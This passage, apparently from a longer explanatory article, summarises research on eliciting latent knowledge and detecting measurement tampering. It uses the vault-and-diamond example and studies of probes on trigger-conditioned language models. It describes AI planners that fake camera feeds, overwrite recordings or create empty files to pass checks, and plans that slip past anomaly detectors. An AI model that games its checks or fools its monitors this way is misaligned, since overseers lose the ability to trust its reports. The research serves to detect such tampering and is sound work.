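All of these checks assume that observations are accurate, or at least that their errors are unrelated to the agent's choices. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report in which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined what happens without this assumption.

In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many moving parts that people can't follow a plan for operating it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a person, meaning that it shows the diamond still in place at the end.

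Some plans make the camera show the diamond by keeping thieves out. Others let the diamond be stolen and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both kinds produce the same video, so a person watching it rates them the same, and the ratings give the search no basis for favoring the first kind. If faking the video is easier than stopping a clever thief, the search may well select a plan of the second kind.

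Here the system selected the plan because it passed the check, whereas in the Gemini incident, looking would have revealed the mistake. In the two-file example, a plan could pass a test for files called "report" and "notes" in archive by creating two empty files with those names.

Adding cameras helps against accidental errors. If each of three cameras independently gives a wrong picture one time in ten, all three are wrong together only one time in a thousand. But a search for plans that look successful on all three cameras will also find any plan that fakes all three pictures, for instance by replacing the recordings on the computer that stores them. The errors are no longer independent, because one action causes them all. Extra sensors still make tampering harder, which may be enough against a weak system, but not against one that can find a way around each new sensor.

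Listing the archive folder again would also miss the empty files, but comparing their contents with the originals would expose them. The comparison works because a person anticipated that trick and chose a check that detects it.

### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues started from the idea that the predictor may contain the missing information. To predict the video correctly, it may have to represent that the diamond is gone and a picture has replaced it. They asked how to train a second model, the reporter, to read this information from the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

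The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A **direct translator** answers according to what the predictor represents about the diamond.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in every training case that people judged correctly, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. They differ only when the video would deceive a person, which is when the reporter is needed. Adding more training examples of the same kind does not solve this problem, and neither does adding more cameras.

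The report considers several ways to break the tie. One is to give people AI assistants to help them label harder cases correctly, but some cases may always be too hard even with that help. Another is to penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, since imitating a person's reasoning should take more computation than reading off a fact. But the predictor may represent the world so differently from us that translation takes even more. Christiano and colleagues looked for a possible predictor that would defeat each proposal, and found no method that survived. They deliberately chose a strict standard, and a method that fails in some imaginable case could still work on the systems people actually build.

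Mechanistic anomaly detection, a later proposal from the Alignment Research Center, looks for unusual internal activity in the predictor instead of trying to translate its knowledge. Researchers first collect cases where they are confident that the diamond is safe, and record how the predictor's internal activity leads it to predict that the camera will show the diamond. If a new plan leads to the same prediction through different internal activity, the system flags the plan. The main difficulty is that a new plan that does protect the diamond may also produce unusual activity.

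### Tests of tampering detection

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper by Fabien Roger and colleagues, tests this problem with four text datasets, one of them based on the vault. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the difficult cases, all the measurements are positive, either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them. A detector has to tell these cases apart without labelled examples of tampering. It can use a language model trained to predict the measurements and a set of easier examples known to be free of tampering.

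The researchers' methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the four sets, but none did as well as was possible with correct labels. Detection is therefore possible to some degree even when every available measurement is wrong, but these methods were not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

Alex Mallen and colleagues reported stronger results later that year in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. Measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to the false answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. An anomaly detector also rated a random untruthful case as more anomalous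 than a random truthful one about 95% of the time.

These models gave off an unusually clear signal because a single name triggered the false answers. In both studies, the researchers created the deceptive cases themselves, and no system was searching for plans that would escape the detector. If a planner rejects every plan the detector flags and keeps searching, the remaining plans include any that fool both the cameras and the detector.
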